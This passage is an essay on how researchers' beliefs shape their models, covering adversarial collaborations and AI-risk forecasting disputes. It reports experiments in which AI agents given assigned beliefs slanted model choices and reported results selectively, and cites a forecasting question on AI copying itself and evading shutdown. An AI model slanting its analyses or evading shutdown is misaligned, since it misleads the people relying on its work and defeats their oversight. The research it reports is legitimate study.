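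In *The new rule in economics*, Andrew Gelman points out that the original study marked results as significant at 0.10 rather than the usual 0.05, and that a table in the reply used 0.20. A blog reader answered that economists have long used 0.10. Gelman does not think researchers should treat significance as a threshold at all, and would have preferred the authors to say openly that their data are noisy.

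The gap in average estimates therefore looks too fragile to rely on. Its statistical significance depends on four of the 71 teams, whether or not those teams made coding errors. Borjas and Breznau also caution that only nine teams were anti-immigration and that researchers' politics were not randomly assigned.

Some of the evidence about extreme results does not depend on the adjustment for discipline. Without any controls, pro-immigration teams were 12 percentage points less likely than all other teams to report a large, significant negative effect, and no more likely to report a large positive one. This fits Breznau and Borjas's essay *Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem*, which says that the average skew was small and the extremes stood out. But this is one of several patterns they looked for, and it may not hold under the critics' other changes to how the results are calculated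 and weighted.

The organisers also asked researchers whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes. According to the supplementary materials, these expectations were almost unrelated to the researchers' politics and had no significant effect on their average estimates. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) notes that in two earlier, similar projects, researchers' beliefs about the hypothesis were not strongly associated with their results. Proponents and sceptics of AI risk differ mainly in what they expect to happen. If the immigration study is a guide, these expectations may influence their models less than political preferences would. But many people have both an expectation and a related political preference, since someone who expects disempowerment will often want stricter rules for AI.

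### Giving AI analysts opposite beliefs

Experimenters can tell AI agents what to believe, whereas they cannot randomly assign convictions to human researchers. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same immigration data and told some that they held a pro-immigration view and others an anti-immigration one. They instructed all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, seeing the results as it went, then chose one of the hundred to report.

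The pro-immigration agents' estimates were on average 2.0 percentage points higher than the anti-immigration agents'. Miao and colleagues put the gap among human teams at 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced about 72% of it. Auspurg and Brüderl dispute that the human gap reflects ideology, so this percentage is less informative than the experiment itself, in which the groups differed only in their assigned belief. When the experimenters shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

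The agents' logs show that the two groups obtained almost identical results in the first round. The gap opened as they chose which models to try next, and widened when they reported results that suited their assigned beliefs. One anti-immigration agent treated a small negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support. A pro-immigration agent with a similar estimate suspected that differences between countries were responsible, and adjusted for them. Pro-immigration agents were also more likely to measure immigration as a flow, which tended to give positive results, while stocks tended to give negative ones. The choice between flow and stock is one of the five that Borjas and Breznau had identified.

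Reviewers mostly missed the problem. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the agents' reports on four different questions, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they examined. Each analysis was defensible on its own, and a reader of the final report could not see the other 99 models. The gap remained about as large when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance which quantity the agents should estimate. Two camps that agree on how to measure human influence could therefore still make their other modelling choices in slanted ways.

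To show whether a reported result is unusual, Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value". Let T be the result of a defensible analysis drawn at random from the model space, and t the result that someone reported. Then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

A small m-value means that few defensible analyses give a result as extreme as the reported one. Miao and colleagues used the agents' models as the set of defensible analyses and found that 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if people reported typical results. They interpret this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that the human teams considered reasonable models that the agents never tried, since about a fifth of the human models used methods the agents didn't use.

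An m-value for disempowerment would need a large model space. In the eight-model example, the bleakest model has the lowest possible m-value, which is 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. The m-value would also depend on who listed the options.

The experiment shows that analysts can reach opposite conclusions through a series of defensible steps, even when no one asks them for a particular answer. It cannot show how strongly a person's real convictions affect their work, because an agent given a belief in its instructions may be acting out a role.

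### Telling a motive from an expectation

Yang points out in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) that a careful reasoner with a strong prior belief and a biased reasoner looking for support can reach the same conclusion. Telling them apart requires watching how they work.

Yang gave four AI agents artificial medical records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were the same in every version, but the exposure was alcohol in some and a COVID-19 vaccine in others. All four agents had earlier rated alcohol as a much more likely cause of cancer than the vaccine. The records also contained information about medical visits and medication after the exposure. Adjusting for these is a mistake when estimating the total effect of an exposure, because the exposure may have caused them.

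In one set of records, the exposure caused cancer, and the mistaken adjustment made the harm look smaller. Yang then built a second set in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. An agent that honestly believed the later information mattered more for vaccines than for alcohol should have used it more often for vaccines in both sets. An agent that wanted to confirm its beliefs should have used it for vaccines in the first set and for alcohol in the second.

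This table gives the share of runs in which each agent's final answer relied on the mistaken adjustment.

| Agent | Harm is real: alcohol | Harm is real: vaccine | No harm: alcohol | No harm: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM switched as motivated reasoning predicts. Claude used the adjustment far more for vaccines when it hid a harm, but never used it in its final answers when there was no harm. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided it throughout, so analysts with strong expectations don't always change their methods to fit them. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. It was clearest in the medical task and weaker in the tasks on election fraud and military conflict.

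Clearer instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. At first, GLM judged the vaccine harmful in 12% of runs and alcohol harmful in all of them, although the data were identical. The vaccine figure rose to 28% when the instructions specified the total effect, and to 46% when they also labelled the later information as coming after the exposure.

Researchers could adapt this test to people who build disempowerment models. Assuming that institutions change slowly makes disempowerment more likely in a model of regulation, because institutions fail to respond to AI, but less likely in a model of adoption, because they are slow to delegate to it. A proponent might assume slow institutions in the first model and fast ones in the second, and a sceptic might do the reverse. Either could have honest reasons. For example, competition may push firms to adopt AI quickly without speeding up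 legislators. But an opponent who saw both models would know to ask for those reasons.

### Steering a simulation towards a result

The immigration researchers and Yang's agents had to work with the data they received, but a simulation modeller also creates the data and so has more freedom. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how far this freedom can go by inventing a statistical method that they did not expect to outperform existing ones.

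Their method, AINET, modifies the elastic net, a standard way of making predictions from many variables while giving little or no weight to the less useful ones. They preregistered a simulation that compared AINET with established methods by the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes coded as 0 or 1, where lower is better. AINET performed almost exactly like the ordinary elastic net and no better than logistic regression, a simpler and much older method.

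Pawel and colleagues then made the method look good in three steps. First, they changed the artificial data until AINET beat logistic regression, which happened when only a few variables mattered, one of them had a curved effect, and there were few events per variable. Next, they removed the elastic net, the closest competitor, from the comparison. Finally, they selected which conditions and competitors to report. Readers would have seen a new method outperform established ones, with no sign of the registered result.

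A disempowerment modeller could do much the same by strengthening the forgetting term until human skill collapses, dropping a version of the model in which people relearn, and publishing only the runs with the most capable AI. Each step can be justified, because modellers often learn how a system behaves by changing its conditions, and a paper has limited room for results. Pawel and colleagues stress that such changes become a problem mainly when researchers report only the results they hoped for.

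"Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies" lists 20 questionable practices: seven in designing a simulation, eight in running it and five in reporting it. Researchers can commit some of them without intending to deceive. They might carefully tune a favourite method but leave its rivals at their default settings, or stop adding runs once the favourite is ahead. In a disempowerment study, a modeller who takes the risk seriously might spend weeks making AI capabilities realistic but represent all of government with a single constant, because they know AI better. A sceptic who knows government well might neglect AI in the same way.

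Pawel and colleagues set out to mislead and do not accuse other modellers of doing the same, so their demonstration does not show how many modellers steer their simulations in this way.

### Two specification curves for social media

Reporting every result does not settle a dispute if the two sides disagree about which results to include. Psychologists have had this problem with social media and teenagers' mental health. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran specification curves on three large surveys of young people. They found that digital technology use was associated with slightly lower well-being but explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between adolescents, a correlation of about 0.06. They considered this too small to justify a change in policy.

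Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2022) answered with a specification curve of their own. They analysed social media separately from other screen use, such as television, and girls separately from boys. They also left out some control variables that social media might affect. They concluded that teenagers who use social media more tend to have worse mental health, and that this is particularly true of girls.

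Both sides can defend their choices. A curve that covers all kinds of technology suits a question about screens in general, but it can hide a larger association for one activity or one group. The control variables raise the same difficulty as the later medical visits in Yang's experiment. If social media harms a girl partly by damaging her relationship with her parents, adjusting for that relationship removes some of the harm from the estimate. If girls who get on badly with their parents turn to social media for company, omitting the adjustment makes social media look more harmful than it is. Researchers who survey each person only once often cannot tell these two cases apart.

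Miao and colleagues used the same controversy in their experiment with AI agents, giving them data from the Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance Survey, which covers American adolescents. Agents told to believe that social media harms teenagers reported larger effects than agents told to doubt it. Opposite beliefs can therefore produce this kind of disagreement, but the experiment does not show that they did so among the psychologists, who had substantive reasons for analysing the data differently.

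If the two sides had built a joint model space, they might have agreed to report social media and television separately, since neither would have had to give anything up. They would have found it harder to agree on the control variables, and might have had to run every model both with and without them. Readers could then have seen how much of the dispute depended on the choice of controls.

### The growth curve in *AI 2027*

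*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes AI progress that accelerates rapidly and may end in catastrophe. A supporting forecast estimated when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One of its methods extrapolated the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person.

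If the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, it grows exponentially. The model also allowed for faster, "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Let T₀ be the time that the first doubling takes, and suppose that each later doubling is shorter than the previous one by a fraction a. The time needed for n doublings is then

t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a

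As n increases, t approaches T₀/a but never exceeds it, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. *AI 2027* made each doubling 10% shorter than the last in its superexponential runs, so a is 0.1 and that date comes after ten times the length of the first doubling.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the time horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes six months.

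| Time horizon to reach | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one working year (2,048 hours) | 11 | 66 months | 41 months |
| About 1,000 working years | 21 | 126 months | 53 months |
| Any length at all | No limit | Never | 60 months |

Without the superexponential assumption, AI reaches a time horizon of one working year about two years later, and 1,000 working years about six years later. Reaching a one-year horizon would take 52 months if each doubling took only 5% less time than the last, and 111 months if each took 10% more because the remaining skills were harder to automate. The published forecast also used a second method and assumptions about how much AI would speed up its own development, so removing the superexponential assumption would not shift its dates by exactly these amounts.

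In June 2025, a pseudonymous physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal mainly criticised the superexponential curve, arguing that the authors had given little justification for it, that it fitted past progress poorly, and that it made the forecast strangely insensitive to what AI can do now. The equation supports the last point. If the time horizon in the example started at just under a second instead of one hour, AI would need 12 extra doublings to reach one working year. That would add six years with regular doublings, but only a little over one with the superexponential curve.

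Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for the project and accepted some of the criticisms. The authors revised the model but still thought superexponential growth was plausible. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and that an AI able to match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. This is a good reason to expect growth to speed up at some point if AI gets that far, but it does not show that the speedup has already begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last.

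At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model. The new one keeps a setting for whether successive doublings become easier or harder, so readers can now vary the disputed choice. When first published, it forecast the full automation of coding several years later than the old model had. The project attributed most of this change to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that point, so the later date does not mean that the project conceded titotal's point about the curve.

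Nothing in this exchange shows that either side reasoned from a motive. The forecasters expected rapid progress and chose a curve that produces it, but they would have made the same choice if they had simply found the arguments for it convincing. titotal's scepticism might equally have come before the criticisms or followed from them. Unlike Yang, readers had no second version of the problem in which the same curve would have favoured the other side. Readers could run the model with and without the curve because the forecasters had published their code, but by then both sides knew which answer the curve gave. Some of the forecasters have since written a joint article with critics of their views.

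## Whether opponents in other sciences agree on tests, and whether the tests move them

titotal and the *AI 2027* forecasters argued about a growth curve after both sides had seen what it did. In psychology and neuroscience, some opponents have agreed on a test first, and enough of these projects have finished for someone to ask the participants how it went. Isch and colleagues searched for published adversarial collaborations in spring 2022, added a few others that they learned of, and wrote to all 87 people involved in 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects took part.

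### What the participants reported

One question was whether either side had shifted its beliefs by the end. Of 29 respondents, 10 said yes (34%), 7 said no (24%), and 12 gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated (41%). In some of the complicated answers, the two sides had partly settled their dispute by learning when each theory held. One respondent rejected the question, saying that scientists' prior beliefs are "not relevant for science".

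People who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, which would be surprising if any of the 13 projects had produced a clear defeat. Isch and colleagues suggest that people whose theories did well may have been more willing to reply, that such projects may rarely produce a clear winner, or that motivated reasoning may persist even in such projects. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not justified it, since they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

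Participants were much more positive about the work itself. Most found it harder than their usual projects but thought the product was better, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances. Most reported little or no conflict, perhaps because arbiters had prevented it. Arbiters described pausing heated meetings and negotiating with the two sides in separate email threads. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

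Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey. Isch and colleagues had found one abandoned project, whose members gave up on a joint paper and published separately, and they expect that other failures never became public. The survey therefore cannot show how often opponents fail to agree on a test. It is also weak evidence of how often tests change people's beliefs. Of those who took part, 34% reported a change of belief, but the share would be 11% if none of the 58 people who did not take part saw one, and 78% if all of them did. Isch and colleagues also relied on what people remembered, because nobody had recorded their beliefs before and after.

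Many participants unexpectedly came away more sceptical of behavioural science in general, having watched opponents make different choices from their own and seen how much depended on those choices. One had become convinced that researchers design a considerable number of experiments in ways that help to support an argument, which is relevant to motivated construction.

### Agreement on a measure but not on its meaning

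Isch and colleagues wrote to the members of two projects that have since published full results. One project, reported in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), brought together psychologists from three camps on politics and rigid thinking. One holds that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, another that neither side is more rigid, and the third that people at both political extremes are more rigid than moderates. The first two views contradict each other, but the third is compatible with either.

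The camps began by listing 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. Each member rated every measure alone, noting, for example, whether it really measured ideology, and then the team met to compare ratings. They dropped any measure that even one member thought was seriously flawed. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. This appears to be the project Clark described to Times Higher Education, although she said there were 50 measures.

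The team then asked 2,012 people to rate political statements and sources of information, so that it could choose material that favoured neither side. One pair of statements was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the two preregistered studies, 6,181 people rated the accuracy of such statements from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence, and rated them again. The team treated a smaller rise in the rating as a sign of greater rigidity. The moderator who ran the analysis had not led work for any camp and had no part in the design.

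Conservatives and liberals raised their ratings by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the group and the study. The next table combines the two studies and shows how much smaller or larger the change in ratings was for each standard deviation of conservatism or extremism.

| What the researchers measured | Difference in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism in general, self-rated | −0.95 | Yes |
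| Conservatism on social issues, self-rated | −1.04 | Yes |
| Conservatism on economic issues, self-rated | −0.63 | Yes |
| Conservative attitudes to specific social topics | +0.15 | No |
| Conservative attitudes to specific economic topics | −0.13 | No |
| Extremism in general | −1.53 | Yes |
| Extremism on social issues | −1.03 | Yes |
| Extremism on economic issues | −1.34 | Yes |

The result therefore depends on how political views are measured. People who called themselves conservative were slightly more rigid, but people with conservative attitudes to topics such as abortion were not. Extremists were also slightly more rigid, most clearly in the second study, for which the team recruited extra people who described themselves as very liberal or very conservative. Extreme conservatives were often the most rigid, but for attitudes to economic topics, the link between extremism and rigidity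 was stronger among liberals.

Bowes and colleagues chose not to fix in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. They considered any cut-off arbitrary, found no suitable benchmark in earlier research, and wanted to interpret the results together. All seven agree on the size and direction of the effects and doubt that these effects have much practical use. But they also write that believers in conservative rigidity and believers in symmetry will each see reasonably strong support for their own view.

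A decision rule would have settled this, but the choice of rule would have determined the winner. If the camps had agreed to count any statistically significant link that appeared in both studies, the link with conservatism would have counted on two of the three self-ratings, because very small effects reach significance in samples this large. If they had agreed to ignore any gap below 0.2 standard deviations, the usual mark of a small effect, the symmetry camp would have won, because the gap between conservatives and liberals was 0.11 in the first study and 0.10 in the second. The gap drops to about 0.05 when the samples are pooled, probably because the second study had twice as many liberals as conservatives and everyone in it moved less.

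*Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* registered 20% as a problematic level of support for restrictions. But only the proponents set that benchmark, and critics who had not agreed to it could still say it was the wrong one.

Bowes and colleagues did change their minds on one point, the question researchers should ask. They write that researchers, including themselves, may need to update their beliefs and should stop asking who is more rigid. They propose studying when and where ideology predicts rigidity, a question none of the three camps had started with.

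### A test with pass marks

The other project, Cogitate, went further and registered what would count as success or failure. It addressed consciousness research, where researchers' designs seemed to decide their conclusions. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), Itay Yaron reviewed more than 400 experiments and found that he could usually predict from the design alone which theory an experiment would support.

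Fourteen people met in Seattle in March 2018 to plan a fairer test, hoping to compare three theories of consciousness, and their discussions continued for another nine months. They never found predictions that would distinguish global neuronal workspace theory from higher-order theories, which also emphasise the front of the brain, so they left higher-order theories for another project. Even willing opponents with expert help could not agree on a test for every pair of theories.

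The two remaining theories differed more. Workspace theory, developed chiefly by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is crucial to this. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, places consciousness mainly towards the back. Both men co-wrote the plan that Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

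*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Laboratories with no stake in either theory showed 256 people images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in patients with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull. For the scanner data, they tuned their analysis on a third of the participants and tested the theories on the rest.

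| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a computer decode what the person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front | At the front too | Type of image at both, but its orientation clearly only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back, but the front responded only to the appearance |
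| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Front and back, briefly | Neither pattern on the registered measure |

Workspace theory's clearest failure was its prediction that the front of the brain would respond when the image disappeared. None of the 655 electrodes there recorded the predicted pattern, although the same analysis found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, and the lack of it was that theory's clearest failure. The theory passed the test of duration, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back recorded activity that lasted as long as the image.

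### How the two camps responded

Daniel Kahneman, who advised the project leaders, had warned them that when adversaries face an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they invent ways to accommodate it. Quanta Magazine reported both sides' reactions when the team presented its first results in New York in June 2023. Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, said that the results corroborated the theory's overall claim and that the missing synchrony might be due to limited sampling. Dehaene was pleased that the front of the brain had responded even to images irrelevant to the task. He suspected that the later response was missing because participants' minds had wandered by the time the image disappeared.

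Both explanations are possible, but the data support Boly's better. Ferrante and colleagues had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas where integrated information theory predicted synchrony, compared with 472 at the front of the brain, and they accept that this could explain the failure. They are less sympathetic to workspace theory because frontal areas responded strongly when the images appeared, which shows that the equipment could detect a response there, and because a screen going blank is a clear change in what a person experiences.

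Although Dehaene had agreed to the experiment, he also complained afterwards that the project had set easier tests for integrated information theory and had not tested its mathematical core. Tononi had been particularly keen on this experiment, while Dehaene preferred a second one, in which people played a video game and sometimes failed to notice images.

One person at the event, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, did concede. In 1998, he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would find the brain activity that underlies consciousness within 25 years. The 25 years were up, and Koch gave Chalmers a bottle of Madeira. The bet had a deadline and a simple claim, and Koch could lose it without giving up a theory.

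### Whether the rules held

The neutral researchers mostly followed the registered plan when judging individual predictions. They applied the pass marks, reported the failures in a paper that the theorists also signed, and listed their departures from the plan. For example, they kept three patients whose task performance fell slightly short of the registered standard, because such patients are hard to recruit.

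The rules were lenient, though, because a theory could pass the duration test if the predicted pattern appeared for just one feature of the image. Integrated information theory passed even though information about which way a face was turned faded from the back of the brain after half a second, while the face was still on screen. When the registered measure of synchrony supported neither theory, the researchers tried another, whose results fitted workspace theory better. They labelled it exploratory, so readers can discount it.

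More seriously, the project had no rule for combining the separate results into a judgement on each theory. At the New York event, a chart showed more green marks for integrated information theory, and the audience reacted as if it had won. The project leaders insisted that nobody had. Ferrante and colleagues decline to give a verdict in the final paper, which has separate discussions by the neutral team and the two camps. They call for a formal method of combining evidence.

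The rules also didn't say how much a failure would count against a theory. The team had acknowledged in advance that theorists could respond to a failed prediction by changing their account of where consciousness arises while keeping the theory's mathematical core. It had also registered the decoding prediction as non-critical for integrated information theory, which concerns information within the brain's own network, not what an outside observer can read from it. By Chis-Ciure's standard, a success counts only if failure would have counted against the theory, so supporters of integrated information theory should claim little credit for the decoding result.

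The dispute has continued. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) describes further tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. But Kahneman thought adversarial collaborations could be worthwhile even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because other people might. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) makes the same argument. Nobody appears to have measured whether Cogitate changed the views of researchers outside the two camps.

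### When a shared test misses the point

Opponents may be able to agree on a test only because neither has much at stake in it. According to Nautilus, Cogitate could compare its two theories only through predictions that did not test the core claims of either. INTREPID, which is comparing integrated information theory with active inference and a third theory, has the same difficulty, and Robinson and colleagues therefore warn that a test every theory can address may be peripheral to all of them.

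Robinson and colleagues' own experiment is an example. Under active inference, the theory that what we see changes only when we actively sample the world, even a silent shift of attention counts as sampling. The obvious test would be to stop all sampling and see whether experience still changes, but they think this may be impossible unless the person is unconscious, so they test only a weaker prediction about eye movements. If eye movements make no difference, they will count that as strong evidence against the theory, but a supporter could still say that some sampling took place in both conditions.

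INTREPID addresses this by running several experiments, each built around one theory. Abbatecola and colleagues designed one on the eye's blind spot to test integrated information theory's claim that the brain's connections can distort perceived space even where there is no neural activity. The confidence levels that the theories' leaders registered determine how much each result counts. Robinson and colleagues ask people not to judge the theories until all the results are in.

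This is fairer than relying on a single compromise test, but it gives theorists some control over how much a result can count for or against them. A leader who registers low confidence about a rival's experiment has little to lose or gain from it. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* raises a different objection, that scientists normally revise their theories when they get new evidence, so even a long and expensive project may not eliminate any theory. INTREPID's scheme can show how much support each theory has lost, but it cannot stop a theorist from then proposing an amended version.

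### Help from language models

Agreeing on a test takes months of discussion, and AI might shorten it. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, tried this on a dispute about how people judge crowds. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to an ethnic minority. The two camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate it more when that group is also a minority where the viewers live.

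Large language models extracted and organised the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments to test them. Human researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants generally overestimated the size of the minority, and did so more when it was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

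The data may be the main reason for that. The question was narrow and the answer was clear, whereas Bowes and colleagues found tiny effects, and in Cogitate predictions on both sides failed. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with one without AI assistance, so they cannot say whether the models saved time or helped anyone change their mind.

They also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. But in a dispute about disempowerment, a proponent who worries that AI already influences which options people consider would have a reason to object if a language model drew up the list of forks. The camps could reduce this problem by writing their own lists first and using the model only to find gaps and duplicates.

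### What carries over to models of disempowerment

In all these projects, observations could produce a result that neither camp had built into the test. Nobody could have worked out from the two theories of consciousness that none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain would record the predicted pattern. The builders of a disempowerment model can also be surprised, but mostly by what their own assumptions imply. A proponent whose model ends well has learned that those assumptions do not lead to disempowerment, and should repair the argument or become less confident in it. A sceptic who sees a model end badly learns only that being right requires at least one of its assumptions to be false, and will usually already suspect one.

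Unwelcome results would also be easier to explain away in disempowerment modeling. Dehaene's suggestion about wandering minds could be tested with a further experiment in which participants have to watch for the moment when the image disappears. But someone who dislikes the outcome of a disempowerment model can replace an equation, and often no experiment could show that the new one is worse. A joint verdict on the whole model space is therefore likely to persuade fewer people than Cogitate's results, which did not persuade the leading theorists.

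The work that opponents did before collecting data should transfer better. Bowes and colleagues reduced 44 measures to one mainly by argument, and Cogitate's theorists spent months turning broad theories into testable predictions. Proponents and sceptics could do the same for human influence. They could list every measure that modellers have used, rate each one separately, and then meet to discuss where their ratings differ. They might find that they have been using the same word for different things, which would be useful to know even if they never ran a model.

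People modeling disempowerment risk should probably not copy the rule that one objection removes a measure. The rule gave Bowes and colleagues a measure that everyone accepted, but their results apply only to that measure, and they expect that other measures would almost certainly have given different results. In the five-person committee with two AI members, each camp would strike out the count that suits the other, which might leave a measure that neither side minds because it captures very little. One arbiter in the survey by Isch and colleagues credited the quality of adversarial collaborations partly to a "multiverse approach". For the committee, that would mean publishing both counts so readers can see that the dispute is about what it means to have power.

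## What happened when AI-risk proponents and sceptics worked together

Proponents and sceptics of AI risk have worked together several times, but mostly to compare forecasts and policies. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised the largest of these efforts, starting with a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", who are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss their forecasts, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's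 views.

Some readers thought the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the specialists spent too much time with people who agreed with them. FRI designed a smaller, more intensive project to find out whether better discussion would help.

### Eight weeks of discussion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 proponents in April and May 2023. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all taken part in the tournament and had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. The proponents were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved them.

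The two groups argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where the pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be unusually important, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median proponent spent 31.

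Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Proponents, start | Proponents, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
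| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because proponents became less worried. Six of them lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and politicians were starting to take the risk more seriously. These three might have lowered their forecasts even if they had not talked to any sceptics.

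Another of the six moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover". Under FRI's definition, a future in which people survive in large numbers but permanently lose control to AI is not an existential catastrophe. This participant's forecast of catastrophe could therefore fall even if they thought humans were just as likely to lose control as before. This matters for anyone using the project as evidence about disempowerment, because its main question was about existential catastrophe.

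FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- the groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments
- they expected different things to happen by 2030
- they expected different things to happen in the longer term
- they had deeper differences in worldview that went beyond AI

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem. In a final survey, proponents correctly reported that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone would be very hard. Sceptics correctly reported that proponents thought nobody knew how to give AI safe goals and that competition would make developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to develop. Still, after eight weeks it is hard to argue that the sceptics disagreed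 simply because they had not heard the proponents' case.

Some of the same researchers later published a paper in *Risk Analysis*, which Tetlock (2025) lists as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

### How much one answer would matter

FRI wanted to test whether the groups disagreed about the near future, so it looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions and developed four questions in more depth. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person must think catastrophe would be if the event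 did not happen.

FRI ranked the questions by their value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. It uses a quantity that compares two probabilities, q and p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is how much better a forecast of q would score than a forecast of p, on average, if q were right. The scoring rule is logarithmic, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would on an ordinary scale. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in question. The value of information is then

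VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

In one of the report's examples, Alice thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that AI will be found to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if this happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, the formula gives this question a value of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question is worth about 2% of the maximum.

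The next table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the questions. The figures in a row may come from different people, so they are not always exactly consistent.

| Event by 2030 | Proponents: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
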